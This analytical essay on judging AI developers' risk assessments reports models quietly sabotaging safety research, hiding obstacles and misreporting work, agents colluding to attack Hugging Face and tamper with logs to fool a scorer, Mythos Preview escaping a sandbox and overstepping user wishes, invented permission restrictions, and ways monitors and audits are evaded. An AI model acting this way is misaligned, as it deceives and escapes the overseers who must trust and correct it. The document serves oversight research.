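One informal report on harmless tasks already points the other way. Keltan, a user who works for MIRI, a research institute concerned with extinction risk from AI, makes videos about that risk. thezvi quotes Keltan as saying that Astra seems to put subtle mistakes into work related to MIRI but not into similar work for a youth arts charity. Making such videos doesn't involve attacking a system or training a misbehaving model, so unease about dangerous techniques doesn't obviously explain the difference. But Keltan knew which project each video was for, has negative feelings about OpenAI, and was comparing different kinds of video. A proper test could have Astra make matched videos for two invented organisations, with people judging them without knowing which organisation each was for.

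Even if unease fully explains the behaviour, the model has still done something wrong. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thinks the drive behind the behaviour isn't "all that malicious", though he agrees it is a misalignment. Neel Nanda answers that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. A researcher who gets a refusal can find another way to do the work, but one who gets a secretly weakened result may conclude that a good safety technique doesn't work.

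If the milder reading is right, the developer can reduce the model's unease by teaching it which kinds of safety research are legitimate, and can train it to say openly when it is holding back. If the alarming reading is right, the same training might teach the model to produce more convincing excuses, and the developer should stop giving it safety research at all. Until the developer knows which reading is right, it can protect its research under either one by repeating important safety work with a model that shows no gap.

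The concealment may outlast the original problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol later in November. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

### Tracing the behaviour back to training

A developer can also look for the cause in the model's training by examining earlier versions of the model and changing the data. OpenAI found that the gap was almost zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning and widened to 6 points during it. This makes it unlikely that Astra picked up an aversion to safety research from its pre-training text, unless reinforcement learning brought out an aversion that was already there.

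IT之家 reports that OpenAI then found a possible cause. In certain tests, one of the graders used in reinforcement learning scored quiet underperformance above both an open refusal and a complete job. A third possible explanation is therefore score-seeking, in which Astra has learned that quietly doing less on a dubious task earns the highest score. Unease could still play a part, since it may determine which tasks Astra holds back on while the grader's scoring determines how. OpenAI doesn't know whether the grader caused the behaviour.

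Another possible cause was a set of examples used in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. After training on these examples, models more often invented restrictions on their permissions and stopped work on safety grounds. OpenAI calculated how the examples had changed the model's weights and subtracted that change from the finished Astra. Astra then did better on safety tasks, and the gap disappeared. But further experiments didn't show that the examples could produce the behaviour by themselves.

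These two results are compatible. The examples might have taught Astra to back away from certain tasks, and reinforcement learning might then have rewarded it for doing so quietly. In that case, removing either would help, but neither alone would be enough to cause the problem. The subtraction is also crude, since it may have removed other things Astra learned from the same examples. OpenAI would have stronger evidence if it retrained the model without the examples and the gap never appeared, but this would cost far more.

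The training evidence mildly favours the innocent explanation. If a faulty grader and overcautious examples are enough to produce the behaviour, there is less need to suppose that Astra has a long-term goal of defeating safety research. The evidence doesn't rule out such a goal, because the goal would also have come from training.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

OpenAI could rerun Astra under altered conditions, but the investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had to rely mainly on records. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

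OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, the collection of hacking exercises it later used to test Astra. The agents were supposed to work alone, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had accidentally been given a task that was impossible to complete in the permitted way, a flaw that affects an estimated 30–40% of the exercises.

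Contrary to early accounts, METR's inquiry suggests that stealing the solutions was not the agents' main reason for breaking in, because they already had what they needed to produce a correct answer to any of their tasks. They had worked this out within hours of making contact with one another, more than two days before the attack.

The agents carried on because they thought the automatic scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the permitted method, even if its answer was correct. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it. But OpenAI hadn't included a check on the method, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

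Like other parts of the record, this fits score-seeking better than it fits a wish for power or harm. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, they always wrote that they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, never people. They also showed no interest in altering their chain of thought, which an agent trying to hide its motives from people would have had good reason to do. Their reasoning may have reflected what they had learned in training, because OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or penalising the chain of thought.

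However, a simple form of score-seeking doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, to gather information for the others. Many of these agents had little to lose, because they had already seen the answer to their own task and believed the scorer would fail them for it. But an agent interested only in its own score would have gained nothing by helping. METR attributes the cooperation to a belief that the research would be broadly useful and to a general inclination to help "peers". One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances.

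Ignorance of the rules is a much weaker explanation. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began quickly took part, even though they recognised that this was unethical and outside their task. Clearer instructions alone probably wouldn't have stopped them. Removing the impossible tasks might have helped more, since these led agents to look for ways to cheat. But a developer can't remove every impossible task from real work, so it would also have to train agents to report when they can't finish a task.

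The inquiry has serious limits, and some directly affect its conclusions about motive. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, so the investigators couldn't question it or test their explanation on it. For instance, they couldn't tell the same agents that the scorer checked only the final answer. If METR is right, the attack would then have been pointless, and most agents should have dropped it.

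The investigators also had around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that its AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's conduct without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. Such errors would make the attackers' motives look more innocent than they were, and so favour score-seeking over the more worrying explanations. METR saw no sign that its analysts were lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

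The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also ended on 13 July, and OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its own systems after that date. METR's explanation would be stronger if those agents were still looking for clues about the scorer, but power-seeking would be more plausible if they were gathering access unrelated to their tasks.

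### When a model expects grading

A deceptive model should behave well when it thinks someone is checking, but a score-seeking model that has learned to exploit faulty graders may cheat when it expects to be graded, because only then can cheating raise its score. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues reported that a model trained on faulty environments misbehaved mainly when it expected to be graded.

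A developer can use this prediction to distinguish score-seeking from a motive the model would rather hide. The developer can give the model the same task twice, once with signs that the result will be scored and once without. More cheating in the scored version suggests score-seeking, while more in the unscored version suggests that the model is waiting until it thinks nobody is looking. If the rate doesn't change, the model may have a habit of cheating that no longer depends on reward, or it may not have believed the signs.

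The answer affects how the developer should interpret its own tests. Tests of a model like the one Qi and colleagues studied would overstate how often it cheats in ordinary use. The developer still couldn't ignore the problem, because much real work involves something that looks like a grade, such as software tests or a manager's target.

### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

An outside assessor often needs to know only whether some harmful motive is plausible, not which one. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR took this approach to AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and to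 non-public information about how they used and monitored these models.

METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to make one that would robustly withstand efforts to find it and shut it down.

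"Motive" has a weaker meaning here than in the Astra investigation. METR was asking whether agents might try something harmful, which they could do for many reasons. For example, an agent might start unauthorised copies of itself to finish a difficult task on time, with no interest in escaping human control. According to the report, agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. This is evidence that they might attempt a rogue deployment, but it doesn't show that any of them had a lasting wish to.

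The Hugging Face attack two months after publication supports METR's judgement that the motive was plausible. Hundreds of agents coordinated over several days without permission, and their aim seems to have been mostly to pass a test. A company could have used METR's conclusion to decide how strong its barriers should be without foreseeing that aim, but it would have needed to know more to train the behaviour away.

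### Whether there is a motive to find

All of these comparisons assume that the misbehaviour has a consistent cause. The *Hot Mess* paper by Hägele and colleagues considers the possibility that it often doesn't. The paper is named after Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become less coherent and harder to describe with a single goal. If the theory is right, failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than scheming.

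To measure this, Hägele and colleagues use their split of a model's error into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not:

Error = bias² + variance

They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

A developer who accepted the theory would put less effort into searching for hidden goals and more into measures that prevent accidents, such as clear instructions, reliable tools and checks that catch mistakes from any source. The question of why a model did something on one occasion may also have no useful answer. The Anthropic research model that called off its attack on a real company usually continued the attack in reruns, so an account of why it "decided" to stop would have predicted its later behaviour badly.

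But a high share of variance doesn't show that a model is free of harmful goals. Suppose an older model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so 25% of its error is incoherent. If a newer model has a squared bias and a variance of 0.05 each, 50% of its error is incoherent. The newer model makes less of both kinds of error, and the percentage is higher only because squared bias fell by a larger proportion than variance. The percentage could also rise while both kinds of error grew. A developer worried about coherent misalignment should therefore look at the size of the bias, especially on questions where a consistent error would be dangerous.

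Inconsistent behaviour can also serve a stable goal. The Hugging Face agents tried several quite different approaches, most of which were attempts to fool the scorer. An analyst who compared only their actions might have called them incoherent. Similarly, a model trying to fail a test without attracting attention could spread its wrong answers over several options, which would increase its variance.

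The Astra results are hard to explain as pure incoherence. Random failures would have been about equally common under both framings, as they were for Sol, and an instruction to be careful should not have widened the gap. Astra responds consistently to the appearance of safety research, but the cause could be much simpler than a goal. A learned habit of backing away from anything that resembles a dangerous request would produce the same gap, even if Astra had no view about whether safety research should succeed.

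The developer can therefore include incoherence in its list of explanations, because it makes a distinct prediction. If incoherence is the cause, results will vary widely between reruns from the same starting point, and no single change to the task will change the rate of misbehaviour much. OpenAI plans to resume its monitor-weakening agents repeatedly from the same point, which can test the first part of this prediction. If the agents disable the monitor in three reruns out of 100, OpenAI may have an accident to guard against. If they disable it in 90, they have a consistent tendency that OpenAI needs to explain, and it can change the task to see what makes the tendency disappear.

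## Judging a developer's published risk assessment

A developer can investigate its model by rerunning it under altered conditions. A regulator, customer or funder usually has only the developer's published report, and has to work out how much of its reassurance comes from a diagnosis of the model and how much from safeguards.

The wording of each claim is a good place to start. "The model would not attempt this" is a diagnosis. "An attempt would fail" and "staff would notice in time to undo the damage" are claims about safeguards. "The model isn't skilled enough" is a claim about ability, but it may depend on a diagnosis too, since a model could deliberately do badly on a test of its skill. A headline such as "the overall risk is low" usually combines all of these, and four questions help to separate them:

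1. What motive does the developer rule out?
2. How likely was that motive before any testing?
3. How would the tests have caught it?
4. What would still prevent harm if the tests had missed it?

The order of the questions matters because each answer limits the next. If the tests could not have detected the motive, the reader has only the estimate made before testing, and the safeguards have to deal with whatever risk remains.

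### Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April alongside Claude Mythos Preview, is good to practise on because it separates the two kinds of evidence. Its alignment assessment estimates whether the model would attempt something harmful, and its monitoring and security assessment estimates whether an attempt would succeed. Anthropic concludes that the risk of significant harm from the model's misaligned actions is "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but also its riskiest, because the model is more skilled and staff give it harder work with less supervision.

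The harm in question is mostly indirect. Anthropic is concerned that the model might do something now, such as corrupt safety research, that makes a disaster with a later model more likely. It describes six pathways to harm and rates every factor that reduces the risk as weak or moderate.

| Pathway | Reasons to think the model wouldn't try | What would limit the harm if it did |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research slightly badly, very often | Moderate (no sign of the motive); weak (training rewards good work on similar tasks) | Weak (monitoring); moderate (staff check its work) |
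| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Moderate | Moderate (monitoring); weak (staff check its work) |
| Planting weaknesses in code for later models to use | Moderate | Moderate (monitoring); moderate (other security) |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Weak (data checks and monitoring); weak (better checks in future) |
| Copying itself out of the company | Moderate | Weak (monitoring); weak (security and blocking); moderate (an escaped copy could do little) |
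| Running unmonitored inside the company | Weak (might start such a copy); moderate (unlikely to misuse it) | Weak (monitoring); weak (staff would notice the computing power) |

### Which motive, and how likely it was beforehand

Anthropic has "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the six pathways. It mainly rules out coherent misalignment, whether hostile or power-seeking, but not indifference. The model sometimes ignores its instructions and ordinary norms to get past an obstacle to a task. Anthropic acknowledges that an extreme case could amount to one of the pathways, for example if the model worked around a security measure and left a permanent weakness behind. It considers the lack of motive only a weak reason to expect that the model won't start an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company, because the model might do so just to avoid a limit on its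 permissions.

Anthropic is also less sure about a harmful motive that appears only in rare circumstances, which it calls context-dependent misalignment. A coherent harmful goal is more dangerous because it would be active whenever a good opportunity arose, but this also gives auditors more chances to see it. A model with a very narrow trigger could pass almost any audit because it would behave well nearly all the time. The audit is therefore better evidence against a coherent harmful goal than against a motive that rarely appears.

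Anthropic judges how likely coherent misalignment was before the tests mainly from earlier models. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had seen heavy use without signs of a hidden goal, and Anthropic believes they lacked the skill to hide one. Mythos Preview's training was broadly similar, but the jump in ability was larger than between previous releases, so Anthropic gives this argument less weight than before.

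Anthropic also checked whether its training environments could have rewarded power-seeking. An early version of Mythos Preview scored them and gave none more than 18 out of 100. People then reviewed every environment that scored above 5, and the few the model had failed to score. This is useful evidence that training didn't accidentally reward power-seeking. The evidence is weaker if the scoring model already wanted power, since it could have given the worst environments low scores.

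Anthropic describes its prior belief as "moderately strong" but gives no probability. One reader might take this to mean a 1% chance of misalignment, and another 15%. In the invented example with three levels of caution, the first reader would choose light safeguards and the second heavy ones. A reader should therefore check whether the report's conclusion would hold at both probabilities.

### How the tests would have caught a hidden goal

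Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goal in the model. That could mean the model didn't have one, hid one, or had one that the tests never brought out. Anthropic considers hiding unlikely, mainly because it thinks the model is bad at keeping secrets.

Anthropic tested the model's skill at concealment with SHADE-Arena, where a model must complete a secret side task during an ordinary job without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of cases when it reasoned at length in writing, while earlier models almost never did. In another test, an AI investigator tried to get a password out of the model, and no recent Claude model could reliably keep the password secret through a long conversation. A model this poor at concealment would probably have given itself away at some point during weeks of heavy use.

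Anthropic discusses two weaknesses in these tests. The secret is in the model's instructions, and a secret given that way may be harder to keep than a goal that came from training. The model could also have done badly on purpose. It was worse than the older Opus 4.6 at keeping the password, which surprised Anthropic. In a separate evaluation, it once submitted a weaker answer to look less suspicious.

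Anthropic still thinks deliberate failure is unlikely, because the model would have had to choose believable scores without writing down any reasoning about them. This argument is reasonable as long as the model's written reasoning is informative. But a technical error let the code that calculates rewards see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, so training may have taught the model to leave some things out of its reasoning. Anthropic doesn't know how much effect this had.

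A more direct check is to run the audit on models with planted flaws. Anthropic reports four such exercises, and in the most recent one the audit missed the misaligned model. That model introduced flaws into code only during a type of long-running use that the audit didn't reproduce. Anthropic says that its staff don't currently use models in this way, and that its monitors detected the harmful behaviour.

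Both replies are fair, but they change the basis for the conclusion. A real model like this one would have been safe because of how staff happened to use it and because monitors were watching, not because the audit had diagnosed it. A new tool could change how staff use the model, leaving only the monitors as a safeguard.

The audits succeeded in the earlier exercises, including the one with three saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues describe. If each exercise counts as one trial, three successes in four mean that the audit's sensitivity is at least about 25%, with 95% confidence. In related work, the automated audit, running without people, identified seven of ten models instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was quietly doing poor research, which looked like a lack of ability. That behavior is close to the first of Anthropic's six pathways, so the audit is weak evidence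 about that pathway.

### The 24-hour review

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour alignment review before giving its staff wide access, to make sure the model would not damage internal systems. It had not done this for any earlier model. It judged the review successful and released an early version internally on 24 February 2026.

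The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) lists several cases involving early versions. One escaped a restricted environment and then posted about the escape on public websites. Another published internal code against the user's wishes, and a third shut down other jobs besides the one it had been asked to end. Anthropic admits that it was not aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally.

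The review is therefore weak evidence about how the model would behave in real work. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, Anthropic acknowledges that long tasks on networked systems, which worried it most, were hard to test in such a short time. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic relied heavily on its monitoring and on staff noticing problems, even though a diagnosis had formally cleared the model.

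The later discoveries do not contradict the finding that the model had no coherent misaligned goal, because it generally seemed to be trying to finish its tasks. They also strengthen Anthropic's main answer to evaluation awareness, which is that it studies real internal use as well as tests. In this case, real use revealed failures that the tests had missed. But the model did not hide most of these failures, so they don't show that real use would also expose a model that was careful to leave few traces. Anthropic estimated from automated monitoring that the model hid such actions, or was dishonest about them, in fewer than two of every million completions.

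Anthropic then added training environments that penalised this kind of behaviour. It made them unlike both its tests and the situations in which the failures had occurred, so that improvement in those situations would suggest the model had learned something general. All the severe incidents involved versions of the model from before the most effective of these changes.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that testing before deployment is necessary but can't be the main means of control. They would put more emphasis on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated decisions about whether to keep a model in use. The Mythos record strongly supports their conclusion on recklessness, but supports it less clearly on hidden motives.

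### What remains if the tests missed something

Most of Anthropic's monitoring of internal use happens after the model has acted. AI monitors read records of its work, and researchers review roughly 50 of the records each week. In tests, the current main monitor flagged 94–97% of attempts at SHADE-Arena's side tasks. But when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system, the best strategy got past the monitor almost every time. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find the system's weaknesses by itself. It has removed the details of these weaknesses from the public report, which is sensible but prevents outside readers from judging how serious they are.

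Anthropic has measures to block actions before they cause harm that staff can't undo, but it had not tested these measures against the six pathways, and it thought the model could probably get past at least one of them.

A reader should also look for what the safeguards don't cover. The update states that this monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations, and that test environments were sometimes misconfigured. The earliest of Claude's break-ins during misconfigured evaluations had already happened, unnoticed, when Anthropic published the update.

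One of Anthropic's arguments for its monitoring is weaker than it looks. Anthropic expects that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitors another chance to catch it. To support this, it considers a model that has many opportunities and attacks at random, at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack. Such a model has about a 37% chance of never attacking, a 37% chance of attacking once and a 26% chance of attacking at least twice. Anthropic adds the first and last figures to get a 63% chance that the model attacks either never or more than once. But a model that never attacks gives the monitors nothing to catch, and among models of this kind that do attack, 58% would attack only once. That share would be larger at a lower attack rate and smaller at a higher one, where repeated attacks would be likely, as Anthropic expects.

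### Testing one pathway both ways

The simplest way to find out what a conclusion depends on is to suppose that the diagnosis is wrong and then, separately, that the safeguards fail. A reader can apply this test to the pathway in which Mythos Preview corrupts the training data of later models.

If the diagnosis were wrong and the model wanted to do this, two factors would still limit the risk, but Anthropic rates both as weak. The first is that automatic filters cover much of the training data, though not all of it, and staff check samples. The second is that Anthropic expects later audits and monitoring to be better, but it did not have those improvements in April. The task would still be hard, because the model would need to add enough bad examples to change its successor but few enough to escape notice. The risk might be modest, but Anthropic's evidence would no longer show that it was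 very low.

If the diagnosis were right and the safeguards failed, the risk would still be low. A model with no wish to corrupt its successors would have little reason to interfere with the data, and Anthropic doesn't think the model's known recklessness would lead it to do so by accident. The conclusion about this pathway therefore depends mostly on the diagnosis.

Anthropic's assessment of the risk that a model plants weaknesses in code relies much more on safeguards than its assessment of corrupted data does. If the diagnosis of the model's motives were wrong, the model would still have to get past code review, monitoring and limits on network traffic, which Anthropic rates as moderate. A reader who distrusts alignment tests therefore has less reason to worry about this pathway than about corrupted data. If the safeguards failed, though, even a model without any harmful goal could leave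 a weakness behind while working around an obstacle.

Moderate ratings can add up to a very low risk because the model must both attempt harm and succeed, and multiplying two small probabilities gives a much smaller one. But this works only if the assessments of those two probabilities are unlikely to be wrong together. Both of Anthropic's assessments rely partly on the same tests of how well the model keeps secrets. If the model keeps secrets better than the tests showed, it could have hidden misalignment during the alignment assessment and could also evade the monitors.

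Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the model is bad at keeping secrets, with a 1% chance of attempting harm and a 10% chance that an attempt would succeed. There is a 5% chance that it is secretly good at keeping them, with a 20% chance of an attempt and an 80% chance that it would succeed. Multiplying the average chance of an attempt (about 2%) by the average chance of success (13.5%) gives a risk of 0.26%. The correct calculation multiplies within each case before averaging, which gives about 0.9%, more than three times as much.

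### Google's reports on Gemini 4

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate assessments of the model's dangerous abilities, the overall risk of losing control of it, and its alignment.

Google's result on ability was less reassuring than Anthropic's. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes Google's finding that it could not rule out the model approaching a level called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model at this level might be able to undermine or evade human oversight unless the developer adds safeguards. Google uses "tracked" levels like this one to trigger further assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

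Anthropic could argue that Mythos Preview was probably too bad at concealment to have hidden a harmful goal. Google can't make that argument as strongly about Argon, so its case has to depend more on evidence that Argon wouldn't try to hide one and on safeguards that would work if it did. Google treats control measures as a second line of defence behind alignment, and considers chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques. It says it avoids training directly against its monitors, which would teach the model to hide its reasoning.

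thezvi reports two problems with this evidence. Argon recognises tests much more often than before. It can also often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a reason to, though this makes it worse at hard tasks. In one transcript, Argon decided not to hijack a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". If that was the real reason, Argon might act differently where it expected no researchers to be watching.

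thezvi also criticises how Google reaches and presents its conclusions. He often couldn't tell what a score meant, and he thinks Google switched between older models when making comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. His broader objection is to "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then decides how the results look overall. Google's assessment of loss of control is of this kind. thezvi thinks the method works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. He considers the practical decisions of the three leading companies reasonable so far, but complains that none will commit to anything.

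In Google's defence, it added the holistic assessments to tell the public more, saying that managing the risks of rapidly advancing abilities requires greater transparency and accountability. An overall judgement may also be unavoidable, because if no single line of evidence is strong enough, somebody has to weigh the evidence as a whole. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, describes a six-month analysis that drew on hundreds of people. The analysis found that the traditional approach of basing safety on capability, alignment and control was inadequate for today's models.

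But this doesn't fully answer thezvi, because outsiders can rarely show that an overall judgement is wrong. A developer could make that easier by stating in advance which results would change its conclusion. Anthropic devotes a section of its update to observations that could do so, but it names no particular result and mostly promises a new analysis when a new training run might change the conclusion. Google lists the key assumptions behind its loss-of-control assessment separately in its report, so a sceptical reader can suppose each in turn is false and see whether Google's conclusion still follows.

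## Dividing the effort between diagnosis and safeguards

A published assessment describes work a developer has already funded. The developer also has to decide what to fund next, and people disagree about whether diagnosis or safeguards should come first.

### The case for detection first

In *For scheming, we should first focus on detection and then on prevention*, written when o3 was among the most capable models, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues for finding out early whether models are scheming. By detection he means anything that would reveal a scheming model, including tests, monitoring, and later study of saved records. Prevention covers both training a model not to scheme and barriers that stop it from succeeding. He guesses that at least half of the useful measures do both jobs, and thinks developers should simply adopt those and prioritize only among the rest.

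He argues that as long as models can do little damage, a developer gains more by learning from a scheming model than by stopping it. The developer can find out which pressures lead the model to scheme, and can collect natural examples of scheming instead of planting flaws in a model organism. He expects the balance to shift towards preventing harm as models become more dangerous.

Hobbhahn also worries that a developer will train against scheming before it can detect scheming reliably. The model might stop scheming or it might learn to hide it, and the developer couldn't tell which. He thinks a model with a 20% chance of being a hidden schemer and an 80% chance of not scheming is probably worse than one that certainly schemes openly.

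A developer that knows its model schemes will contain it, while one whose model is probably harmless will be tempted to release it. An 80% chance of a harmless model can therefore be worse than no chance, although it would be better for a perfectly careful developer, which could withhold either model just as easily. A commenter on the post extends this to a model that is 99.9% free of hidden scheming, which a company could call safe enough to release even though enough use would eventually bring out the other 0.1%.

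Another commenter objected that an honest model can still go badly wrong, for example by mistaking people's weaknesses for their values and winning approval by exploiting them. Catching schemers doesn't prevent this, but better training objectives might prevent both this and scheming. Someone replied that developers can correct mistakes by trial and error when a model makes them openly, but a schemer hides from correction. That is a good reason to look hard for scheming, although trial and error may work too late if the mistaken model has already helped to shape its successor's motives. The incidents of 2026 partly support the objection, because most of them look more like recklessness than strategy.

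Hobbhahn's premise that models can do little harm no longer holds. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that UK AISI spent five months building. UK AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without the public version's cybersecurity guardrails, broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. By Hobbhahn's reasoning, prevention now deserves more of the effort.

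His worry about hidden scheming has become more pressing, though, because Astra leaves more incriminating material out of its reasoning than Sol did. The two conclusions are compatible because training against visible scheming might reward a model for hiding it, while a network barrier doesn't. A developer who accepts his argument should therefore strengthen its barriers immediately and be slow to train away warning signs that it has no other way to check.

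### Alignment as the main lever

OpenAI calls Astra's alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection. Alignment in this sense is the result the developer hopes training has produced, rather than a diagnosis or a safeguard. The developer needs a diagnosis to find out whether training has produced it.

Relying on alignment makes the most sense where barriers would get in the way of the work. During training, OpenAI depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. Once staff start using a model, they may give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company then relies more on alignment, together with system-level protections and live monitoring. Alignment also protects against a model quietly doing poor work, which it can do without crossing any barrier.

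But a developer can rely on alignment only as far as it can tell that the model is aligned. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that the ability to monitor chains of thought "has no good substitute now" and that its decline deeply worried him. Transformer argues that it is irresponsible to call Astra the most aligned model on the evidence available. OpenAI has better evidence for its comparison of Astra with Sol, since several kinds of open misbehaviour became rarer.

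### The case for safeguards first

The opposing view is that a developer should prepare for whatever a model could do, because a diagnosis is unreliable and a capable model may defeat it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* takes this approach to the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. These requirements depend on the model's abilities, so they apply before anyone has diagnosed its motives.

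A capable model may also defeat safeguards, because the hacking skill that makes a barrier necessary makes it less reliable. UK AISI's simulated company was not a hardened research cluster, so GPT-6.2 Astra's success there doesn't show that it could escape from OpenAI's cluster. Its success does suggest that a barrier needs retesting if it was tested only against an older model such as Sol, which failed every attempt.

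Safeguards still have an advantage, because their failures are easier to discover. An engineer can have a model attack a barrier, see it get through, repair the gap and repeat the attack. When a diagnosis wrongly clears a model, the mistake usually stays hidden until the model does harm. This is a strong reason to build safeguards against sudden, severe harm first, but a weak reason to keep working on them after they have withstood hard attacks. At that point, the model quietly doing poor work may be the larger remaining risk.

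### What shifts the balance

Much of this disagreement arises because people have different models in mind. The best division of effort depends mostly on how much harm the model could do, whether people could reverse that harm, how reliable the tests are, and whether anyone will act on a bad result.

A model that only answers questions about train times can do little harm even if it is hostile, so its developer can learn about its motives from ordinary use. A model that can break into company networks might do great harm the first time it tries, so its developer needs to put safeguards in place before diagnosing its motives. When those safeguards leave much of the risk in place, greater potential harm also makes diagnosis more valuable.

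When staff can undo a mistake, letting it happen once can be a way to learn without much harm. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that, IT之家 reports, can stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. This limits how far a mistake spreads, but it can't recall a stolen file. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them, and its own network barriers no longer apply, so it has to do nearly all of its diagnosis before release.

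A weak test can justify adding a restriction, but rarely removing one. Krywko describes a further reason for caution in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote that they recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. A developer whose tests have this problem would gain more by making them realistic than by running them more often.

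Finally, a diagnosis is useless if the developer will proceed whatever the result. OpenAI uses signs of misbehaviour during training to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also promised to "withhold scaling" if the company's ability to monitor alignment falls below a certain level, but Transformer notes that the level is unclear. Hobbhahn expects that if a developer caught a model in blatant scheming, people would panic for about a week and then largely carry on. A working safeguard that blocks harmful actions doesn't depend on anyone being willing to respond, but one that only raises an alarm does.

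### GPT-6.1 Astra: enough evidence to stop

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it in September after internal safety tests. The model had sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used external tools when doing so was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Mint quotes Saachi Jain as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

The model's behaviour was enough to justify this decision. An indifferent, score-seeking or power-seeking model could have done all of these things. Whatever its motive, the model was unfit for release, especially since OpenAI had designed it to work with little human supervision. OpenAI could also reverse a delay much more easily than it could undo damage on customers' computers.

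Choosing a repair takes more knowledge. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the base model and give it more reinforcement learning. Jain had described a conflict between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. If rewards for persistence caused the overreach, changing the rewards may fix it. But if the model misreports its work because graders tend to believe what it writes, more training with similar graders could make its false reports more convincing.

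OpenAI could test this by giving the model matched tasks, telling it in one version that the grader sees a full record of its actions and in the other that the grader sees only its summary. If false reports appeared mainly in the second version, score-seeking or some other deliberate deception would be more likely. If they were equally common in both, habit or poor memory would be a better explanation.

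### GPT-6.2 Astra: releasing with a weaker diagnosis

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The company found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It was the first model OpenAI had released to reach the company's High level for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to speed up AI research.

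OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthening containment for internal training and testing. It also planned to limit access to versions that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests to a small approved group.

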